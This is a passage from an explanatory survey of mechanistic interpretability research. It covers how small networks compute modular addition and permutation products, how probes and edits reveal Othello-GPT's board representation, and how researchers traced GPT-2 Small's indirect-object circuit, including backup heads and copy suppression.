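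The exact method needs a modulus with suitable factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13. It can't work for primes such as 59 and 113, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets. With a modulus of 66, suppose a neuron's input follows the wave cos(2π · 11a/66). This wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. With a modulus of 67, the wave cos(2π · 11a/67) is highest at 0 and falls slightly at 6 and 61, then slightly more at 12 and 55. The neuron responds to numbers about six apart, almost as if they shared a remainder. It takes neurons with several frequencies to single out the answer, because no single neuron identifies it.

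McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six random frequencies give a modulus of 113 at least a 50% chance that the correct answer scores at least 0.2 points per frequency above every other answer. A modulus ten times larger would need nine for the same chance. The networks they trained, with one to four layers and a range of moduli, followed this trend. Replacing first-layer neurons with single waves usually left accuracy unchanged. When the modulus was 66, networks of every type tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets.

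This account unifies the earlier ones by describing networks in less detail. A clock and a pizza still give different scores to 2 + 6, so predicting when a network will be least confident requires knowing which one it uses. The new evidence also complicates the clock explanation. In transformers with either kind of attention, neurons in the first layer mostly received a wave in a plus a wave in b, while products of waves became important in later layers. If attention had multiplied the waves, those products should have reached the first layer too. McCracken and colleagues also don't know why one-layer networks without trainable input embeddings learn about p/2 frequencies, while adding either those embeddings or another layer cuts this to a handful.

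### Reusable circular addition in a language model

Language models also arrange months, weekdays and hours in circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 to February. Small networks trained on modular addition had made it natural to guess that a language model would instead rotate around a circle of twelve.

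Feucht and colleagues used DAS to trace information through the model. Just before the neurons of layer 18, swapping the learned directions for the month in the question gave an interchange intervention accuracy of nearly 100%. Just after them, that accuracy fell by about 80 points, and the answer could be swapped instead. Probes found no circle of months at that position until layers 22 to 25. The circle was present at the word "August" throughout, but the addition did not appear to use it.

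They then patched between tasks. Copying the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying them from "six months after August" into an addition prompt tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. More than 60% of the patches from months to addition gave the predicted number or that number plus 100. These results are better evidence than a high score on the original task, because nobody had trained the directions to turn months into sums. DAS could in principle have found dormant pathways, as in the disputes over GPT-2.

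The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. They fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. On a circle of 5, 14 looks the same as 4, 9 and 19, so the model has to combine several circles, much as the smaller networks do. Zeroing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and zeroing all the other neurons in that layer reduced accuracy only to 86%. Most of the new errors involved two large numbers, which suggests that the search missed some neurons with long periods.

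Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a general circuit like this one justifies some trust in the model's answers to new questions, provided the circuit controls the output. Sometimes it does not, as Feucht and colleagues found that the model had often computed the right sum even when it gave the wrong month. In failures such as "twenty months after October", patching recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts a sum into a month, and they studied only one model.

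### Permutations as matrices

A permutation is a reordering. Five cards have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call this system the group S5. Modular addition also forms a group, but unlike addition, permutations can give a different result when done in a different order. For example, swapping cards 1 and 2 and then cards 2 and 3 gives a different arrangement from doing the swaps the other way round.

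The networks that researchers have studied most take two permutations, x and y, as input. The correct output is xy, the result of doing y and then x. Each neuron in the single hidden layer adds a number that depends on x to one that depends on y and replaces a negative total with zero. It then raises or lowers the score of each of the 120 possible answers.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that such networks multiply matrices (grids of numbers). A representation of a permutation group assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for xy. On this account, the network finds the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and compares the product with each possible answer z.

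The comparison multiplies the product by the matrix that reverses z and adds up the diagonal of the result. In the "standard" representation of S5, this sum is the number of cards that z and xy send to the same place, minus one. The correct answer scores 5 − 1 = 4, while an answer that differs by one swap scores 3 − 1 = 2. Another representation, called "sign", gives +1 if z and xy both take an even number of swaps or both take an odd number, and −1 otherwise. Adding it lowers the scores of answers one swap away, just as adding a frequency lowers the scores of the nearest wrong answers in modular addition. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the comparison gives 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found is a special case.

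The ablations supported this account. In a network trained on S5, the standard and sign representations explained 85% of the variance in the scores, and using only them reduced the loss by 70%. Deleting the part of the neurons' activations that matched the standard matrix for xy raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, while deleting the parts that matched the separate matrices for x and y had no effect. Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in two kinds of network trained on seven groups.

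The account did not explain which representations a network would learn. These varied with the network's random starting weights, and networks learned the standard representation more often than another of the same size, although the other offers better performance for a given total weight. The account also did not explain how neurons that only add inputs and set negative results to zero could multiply matrices.

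### Permutations as cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each neuron received only a few distinct numbers from the permutations. Permutations that gave a neuron the same number formed a coset, which can be a set of permutations that all move one card to the same place, such as the 24 that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

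One of their example neurons checks whether xy makes that move. The permutation y, which comes first, moves the card from place 5 to some place j. The neuron receives one number that depends on j and another that depends on which place x moves to place 1:

| Place | Number from y, if it moves the card from place 5 here | Number from x, if it moves the card from here to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
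| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If y moves the card from place 5 to place 2, and x moves it from place 2 to place 1, the numbers are −2 and 2 and cancel. They cancel only when the places match, which is exactly when xy moves the card from place 5 to place 1. A positive total activates the neuron, and a second neuron with the signs reversed can cover negative totals. Activity in either neuron therefore shows that xy does not make this move, and the network uses it to favour answers that don't make the move either. The 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place together identify the permutation.

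Stander and colleagues found this kind of pattern in almost every neuron, though some neurons used other families of cosets. They presented their algorithm as a rival to the explanation that the network multiplies matrices. They also warned that it was very hard to be confident in an interpretation, even for such a simple and well-understood task.

### The structure both accounts missed

Wilson Wu (not the Wu who replied to Makelov and colleagues), Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reconciled the two earlier accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They found that both accounts were right about individual neurons, but neither explained precisely how the neurons work together.

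The missing structure is easiest to picture with four cards. In the standard representation, each of their 24 permutations rotates or reflects three-dimensional space. This may move the corners of a tetrahedron, but together they still occupy the same four positions. Wu and colleagues call such a set of points a ρ-set, where ρ (rho) stands for the representation. For five cards, the corresponding ρ-set has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, one for each place.

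In the idealised circuit, each neuron corresponds to a pair of these points, one for a card's starting place and one for its final place. The circuit also has a single direction, and each place's number is the position of its point along that direction. In the table above, the numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Stander and colleagues had found numbers like these in separate neurons, and Wu and colleagues found that all 25 neurons in a circuit share the same five numbers.

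The shared numbers explain why the circuit works. Any answer z consists of five moves, one for each card, and each move has its own neuron. The totals at these five neurons add up to zero, because each of the five numbers appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If z is correct, all five totals are zero and none of these neurons is active. If z is wrong, some totals are negative and others are positive, and the positive ones activate their neurons, which lowers z's score relative to the correct answer. With the numbers in the table, the correct answer scores at least 2 higher than any other answer.

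The matrices describe the pattern in the weights, though no neuron has to multiply matrices to produce this result. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights have the ρ-set form exactly when they fit both the representation account and the coset account. They also solved the puzzle about the standard representation. Its smallest ρ-set has 5 points, so a full circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons, while the rival representation of the same size needs at least 10 points and therefore 100 neurons. Across all the representations of S5, networks had most often learned those with the smallest ρ-sets. Chughtai and colleagues had collected those data for another purpose, so the match is good evidence for the new account.

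### From an explanation to a proof

Each earlier group had run ablations or other interventions and found results that agreed with its own account. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset paper's interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, and the results pointed in the same direction. This showed that such agreement can be weak evidence for an account, so they turned to compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues had introduced in 2024 on the simpler task of finding the largest of four numbers.

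A compact proof uses an explanation to guarantee that a network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. If the explanation captures how the network works, it should allow a computer to establish this without running every input. For the S5 networks, the procedure has four steps:

1. Label each neuron with the representation and ρ-set that it supposedly uses, and build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
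2. Find the smallest lead that the correct answer has over any rival in the idealised network. One run is enough, because changing x and y only rearranges the scores.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate a limit on how far the real network could depart from the idealised one. This limit covers both how much the correct answer could lose and how much a rival could gain.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit. The real network must be right on all of them, so their share is a lower bound on its accuracy.

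Suppose the idealised network gives the correct answer a lead of 2. If the real network's departures could reduce that lead by at most 1.5, the correct answer still comes first. If they could reduce it by 2.5, the procedure can't guarantee a correct answer for that pair, though the network may well be right.

A false explanation produces an idealised network that is far from the real one, which makes the bound weak. The bound is still valid, because step 3 uses the real network's weights. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation is useful here only if it gives a good bound with less computation. For a group of n permutations, the computation grows as n³ for brute force and as n² for the ρ-set proof.

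Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. The ρ-set account guaranteed accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. Computing the bound took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network, because it left so much about the weights unspecified that the outputs could differ from its predictions by more than the correct answer's lead. The representation account gave no useful bound either, because it treated the neurons' central calculation as a black box.

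### The other 55 networks

The remaining 55 networks did not all fail for the same reason. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and judged that 55 of the 100 networks fitted the ρ-set account and 45 did not. (This split matches the numbers that failed and passed only by coincidence.) The average bound was 91.7% for the networks that fitted and 50.4% overall, which implies an average near zero for those that did not fit. About ten networks therefore seemed to follow the explanation but still fell short of the 95% bound.

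The 45 networks that did not fit the account differed from it in two ways. In some, the neurons within a circuit did not share a single direction, and these networks had a higher loss and larger weights, as if training had stopped at a worse solution. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of points. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms, but they did not establish this. All the networks they examined fitted both earlier descriptions of individual neurons. The failed proofs revealed that the explanation was incomplete for nearly half of them.

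A proof can fail even when the explanation behind it is true, because somebody has to translate the informal account into a verification program, and each unnecessarily cautious assumption weakens the bound. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of the coset account may have been too pessimistic, and that the account describes something real. They see proofs and interventions as complementary, because a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation and an unexpected intervention result is strong evidence against one.

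Even a tight bound does not show that the explanation is unique, because another description could lead to an equally fast proof with an equally good bound, and a better one might lead to a faster proof. The ranking of the three accounts is still informative, because all three were tested on the same networks and only one could support a guarantee. The ranking is also relevant to the proposal by McCracken and colleagues that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. They relied on the coset account for permutations, but the proofs suggest that cosets are only part of the explanation there.

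No one has yet shown that the method works where it would be most useful. When there are only 14,400 possible inputs, brute force takes about two seconds and gives a better answer. A language model has far too many inputs for brute force, but no one can explain a whole language model precisely enough to build the idealised version. Feucht and colleagues' account of addition in Llama, for instance, does not cover how the model turns 14 into February.

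## Reading the board inside a network that plays Othello

Othello has far too many possible games for a computer to run a network on all of them, as it can with every sum modulo 113 or every pair of permutations of five cards. But the rules of Othello are exact, so researchers know what a player has to keep track of and can look for it inside a network by training a probe. Since 2022, several groups have studied a network that learned the game from lists of moves, and they have revised one another's accounts of what it represents and how it arrives at a move.

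In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows where each disc was placed, but a disc's current colour also depends on later moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The move it rated most likely was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games could not explain this. They chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

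### Training a probe

A linear probe has a list of weights *w* for each possible label, with one weight per activation. It multiplies each activation in *h* by its weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label *c*, then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(*c*) = exp(*w*_c · *h*) / Σ_k exp(*w*_k · *h*).

A simple program works out the true board at each point in a game, which gives the correct labels. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make those labels more probable, without changing the network. Othello-GPT has 512 activations per layer at each move, so a probe for 64 squares with three possible labels each has 192 lists of 512 weights, one for each label on each square.

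Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. Their linear probes mislabelled at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. A non-linear probe, a small neural network, mislabelled only 1.7% at its best layer, compared with about 25% for the untrained network. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

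The comparison with an untrained network shows that training made the board much easier to read, but not how much of the board's computation the network had done. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a non-linear probe might have computed the board itself. The moves determine the board, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute it from any layer that preserved the moves, much as a very flexible alignment map can carry out the algorithm it is supposed to find.

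### Information that is readable but unused

Even when the network has computed something, it may not use the result. Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, and two activations, h₁ = A + B and h₂ = A − B. Its output is h₁ + h₂, which equals 2A whatever B is.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

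A probe that computes (h₁ − h₂)/2 recovers B perfectly. But B has no effect on the output, because it raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount. Ablating the activations one at a time would not reveal that B has no effect, since zeroing either one changes the output on some inputs.

### What control tasks can detect

Control tasks address a different problem, which is that a probe can memorise labels. A probe for parts of speech, for instance, could memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) therefore gave each word a single random label wherever it appeared, so that a probe could memorise those labels too. They called the gap between the probe's scores on the real and random labels selectivity.

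A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 7 points, so much of its success may come from memorisation. A probe that scores 95% and 60% has a selectivity of 35 points and is better evidence about the network. In part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural-network probes of similar accuracy.

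The random task can mislead. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues objected that it gives "love" a single label although the word can be a noun or a verb, so it mostly rewards memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although other tests suggested that it was highly selective. A network's representation of which word it is reading helps a probe predict random labels, although control tasks assume that nothing in the network does.

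Researchers also have to decide which shortcut a probe's control should rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising only their position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed it.

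No control task would raise a warning about B in the two-activation network, because B really is there.

### What removing information can detect

Amnesic probing does show that the network doesn't use B. The probe for B reads along the direction (1, −1). When A and B are both 1, the activations are (2, 0), and removing the part along that direction leaves (1, 1). The output is still 2, and the outputs for the other three inputs don't change either. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed parts of speech and other linguistic information from BERT in this way and found that high probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the information to predict words.

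If the output does change, the cause may be something else that the removal deleted. Suppose A and B are always equal in the probe's training data, so the activations are either (0, 0) or (2, 0). A probe could then read B from h₁ alone. Removing h₁ changes the output from 2 to 0, which suggests that the network uses B when it actually uses A. The researcher could catch the mistake by testing inputs where A and B differ, but would have to think of A first. A method that removes linear directions can also leave behind a non-linear copy of the feature that its probes cannot detect.

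### Editing the board

Li and colleagues changed the network's internal board rather than removing it. To turn a white disc black, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They had to repeat the edit in each later layer, because the next layer tended to restore the original disc after a single edit. To check whether the network's predictions fitted the edited board, they took its top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on that board, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out.

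The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance after an ablation, since damaging the network would be unlikely to make it pick the legal moves on an impossible board. The probe was also trained only on boards, whereas DAS finds a direction by training on the network's responses to edits. The edits were therefore not fitted to the test, though they could still have worked through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

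### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, a linear probe could read the board almost perfectly. This overturned the conclusion, less than a year old, that the network represented the board non-linearly.

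The two sets of labels contain the same information once we know whose turn it is, as the following table shows. In the table, +1 stands for black and for "mine", and −1 stands for white and for "theirs".

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

The colour is the product of the other two columns, and no weighted sum of those columns has the right sign in all four rows. A linear probe can therefore fail to find the colour in a network that represents both the turn and the owner. A non-linear probe can multiply the two, so the first round's probe probably did some of the computation that Li and colleagues attributed to the network's representation.

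The new probe also made edits simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for the new label to the activations in every layer. The scores below come from their comparison, in which the unedited network made 2.72 errors.

| Probe | Best accuracy | Errors after changing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, by colour | 75.0% | not tested |
| Non-linear, by colour | 98.7% | 0.12 |
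| Linear, by owner | 99.6% | 0.10 |

Adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc worked even better, reducing the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

An accuracy of 75% may look like partial success, but Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, showed that it is not. Garg measured how well a classifier could predict the board from a summary of who placed each disc, without working out any captures. It reached 80% for colours. We can express a probe's score as the share it recovers of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy:

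(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30 for Garg's version of the linear colour probe.

The probe did worse than the baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for owners recovered 92% of the gap between the baseline and the best score that the input allows. That best score is exactly 100% in Othello, but in most probing studies it is unknown, so the same figure can't be calculated as precisely.

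The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it survived the change from colours to owners, because both probes recovered almost the same information and edits with either had almost the same effect. The revision corrected the claim about format, and the linear format let researchers trace the board representation back to individual components. For example, Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares already have discs. Right after those heads, a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

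Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This was true even when they counted only the squares that made those moves legal. The result did not fit the obvious account, in which the network first works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Yet edits to the network's internal board still worked late in the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggested that the network has several circuits for finding moves, some of which do not need the whole board.

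### Many local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argued in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the network probably computes the board and the moves by combining many rules that each cover a small part of the board and are only sometimes right. One rule applies when the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is correct if the move trapped discs between A4 and another of the opponent's discs on D4, but the rule applies whether or not it did. When the rule is wrong, later layers usually correct the board.

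They found similar specialisation in the choice of moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, such as a diagonal line of opposing discs with one's own disc at the far end. In layers 4 to 6, they found neurons that were active almost exactly when one of a few such patterns was present. These neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns. In most of the relevant layers, ablating one of them lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and changed the probabilities of other moves by about 0.03%. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability of the neuron's move by 15% on average, so these neurons seem to suppress moves, perhaps to keep the probabilities of legal moves even.

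This was a larger revision than the change from colours to owners. A single general procedure and a collection of partial rules could both produce a readable board, and edits to that board could work equally well in either case, so probing alone would not have distinguished them. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also had a compact algorithm.

Several readers who commented on the team's post doubted that an algorithm and a collection of local rules are real alternatives. When a computer runs a short program that loops over the board, the processor also performs a long series of local checks. If a short description could generate all of the network's rules, the network might be running a compact algorithm in parallel. Another reader pointed out that updating the board one move at a time could take 60 steps, while the network has only eight layers. These objections seem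 right about the word "algorithm", but experiments can still settle whether the rules are partial. If they are, the network's rare errors should cluster on unusual boards that the rules cover badly. Lin and colleagues proposed this check for later work.

### Later tests of the rules

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules by fitting each neuron with a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activation from at most four yes-or-no checks on the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees kept the network's accuracy high, while replacing them with their average activations reduced it sharply.

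The team then tested whether the rules were as specific as they looked. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They zeroed the neurons whose trees responded to the first pattern and compared positions that contained only one of the two:

| Effect on the legal move | First pattern present | Second pattern present |
|---|---|---|
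| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below a tenth of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Probability fell below a hundredth | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |

The neurons clearly matter more for the patterns that their trees describe. But in over 70% of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so Singh and colleagues concluded that they were missing other mechanisms. Maar (2025) describes one candidate in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*. Singh and colleagues say that Maar's circuits carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not follow the kind of rules their trees can capture.

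### The board representation in 2026

Studies of other models and games support the claim that these networks represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found the board layout in seven language models they trained on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two games with different rules, such as ordinary Othello and a version in which trapped discs disappear. Editing a network's board representation in one game worked almost as well with directions from the other game's probe as with directions from that game's own probe.

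In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) redescribed the representation again, replacing the 192 separate directions with vectors for the squares, vectors for the three labels and a way of combining them. Their probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many weights. Edits with either probe left almost no errors, so they give no reason to prefer one description over the other. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg do not claim that the network itself stores the board in this form.

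Although probes average 99% accuracy, the network also represents some squares less well than others. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that probes were less accurate on squares that did not affect the next legal moves. They traced the difference to training, in which predicting the next move directly encourages the network to represent only the squares that matter for that move. The network learns the others because later moves depend on them and because the same weights process every position in a game. This helps explain why Vafa and colleagues had found the representation fragile, especially when different boards allowed the same moves.

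The training games also matter. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), Vafa and colleagues found that a championship-trained network could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. The account refined over successive rounds therefore describes networks trained on huge numbers of random games, and may not describe every network that predicts Othello moves well.

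Cao and colleagues have since returned to the random-game network and trained linear probes to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones. The probes could also distinguish whether a move was illegal because the square was occupied, because it trapped no discs, or because it was the wrong player's turn. They have not yet edited the activations along the directions the probes found, so nobody knows whether the network uses those directions to choose its moves.

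## The circuit for completing a sentence with the right name

GPT-2 Small learned from ordinary web text, so its 144 attention heads have to serve many tasks at once. One of these tasks, indirect object identification, has become a standard test case for the cycle. If a sentence opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model predicts that the next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, the group behind causal scrubbing, traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Other groups have been testing and revising their explanation since.

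The team filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

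A simple algorithm for the task is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that the heads carry out these three steps.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Ordinary activation patching shows how much a head matters but not which route its influence takes. Suppose head A adds 1 to the logit difference directly and another 2 by influencing head B. Patching A changes the output by 3, which doesn't reveal the two routes. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them. It changes only what one head passes to one receiver, which can be the final output or an input to another head:

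1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and record the activations from both runs.
2. Set the head under study to its value from the three-name sentence, and hold every other head at its original value.
3. Run the original sentence with these settings. The MLP layers recompute as usual, so the change can reach the receiver through them but not through other heads.
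4. Record what the receiver would get in this run.
5. Run the original sentence again, change only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

In the example, path patching gives 1 for the route from A to the output and 2 for the route through B.

The team started at the output and worked backwards. In the first round, they found three heads that directly raised the logit difference and two that lowered it. The first three attended mostly to "Mary", which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. The team checked this by calculating what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these heads name movers.

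The second round looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found four. When the team patched all four, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The third round found the heads that supply those four with information, and the fourth found the heads on which some of those depend. The full circuit has seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
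|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from that name |
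| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") could turn the name movers away from "John" by passing on either the name or its position. To find out which, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Let *p* be 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it points to the other name. Let *t* be 1 if the name signal is right, 0 if it is an unrelated name and −1 if it is the other name. The results roughly followed

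logit difference ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*.

Reversing the position alone changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. The network therefore relies mainly on where the repeated name first appeared, which the three-step algorithm does not specify.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences built from the same template. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

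But a smaller circuit, with only 13 of the 26 heads and no backup or negative name movers, came closer to the full model's logit difference, missing it by 0.1 instead of 0.46. Anyone who judged the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have chosen the smaller one.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which asks whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after both lose the same heads. In the earlier network y = max(a, b), this test would expose the circuit that contains only a, because deleting a stops the circuit but not the network. In general, if F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the model and K any set of heads in the circuit, then

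|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. There are far too many sets to try, so the team sampled them. Removing random sets or whole groups exposed the 13-head circuit as incomplete but left the 26-head circuit looking sound. They then built up sets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. This search found gaps of up to 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, almost the model's entire logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not explain why they did so much damage.

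Their minimality test was more lenient than the usual definition. Each head only had to matter after some set of other heads was removed. Every head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting repetition, repeating the right name should cause errors. The team inserted a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then rated the wrong name more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

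They left the MLP layers almost entirely unexplained. The model could still do the task when any one MLP layer other than the first was removed, but not when all the later ones were removed together.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any heads. They removed all three name movers at once and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had started to copy the name. In the intact model, only four of the eight backups closely resembled name movers. Two others attended equally to both names, and the remaining two attended mostly to "John".

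The team suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might lead it to develop backup components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout.

McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's score. The total effect is how far the score falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers respond to the change. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. Some later attention layers added more to the answer's score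 after the ablation, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. These changes were strongest when a middle layer was ablated, and then made up for about 70% of the loss.

Ablation can therefore understate or overstate a head's contribution. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds nothing while the name mover is present but 2 once it is ablated. Ablating the name mover lowers the total from 3 to 2, which understates its contribution. Ablating the backup as well lowers the total from 2 to 0, which overstates what the backup does in the intact model. The minimality test allows a head's effect to be measured after other heads have been ablated, so a head can pass the test even if it contributes nothing in the intact model.

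Ablating early layers can also give misleading results. In McGrath and colleagues' model, it did great damage, although those layers added almost nothing to the answer directly. A large effect may mean only that later layers need the early layers' output.

### What the negative heads do

Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative name movers make the model less confident so as to reduce its training loss when it is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of these heads on general web text and found a broader role, which they called copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love" because the word has just appeared. The head attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. In sentences about Mary and John, the name it suppresses happens to be the right answer.

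They found support for this in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, attending to a token made its score one of the ten that fell most. For 95.7% of tokens, predicting the token made the head attend to it more than to any other.

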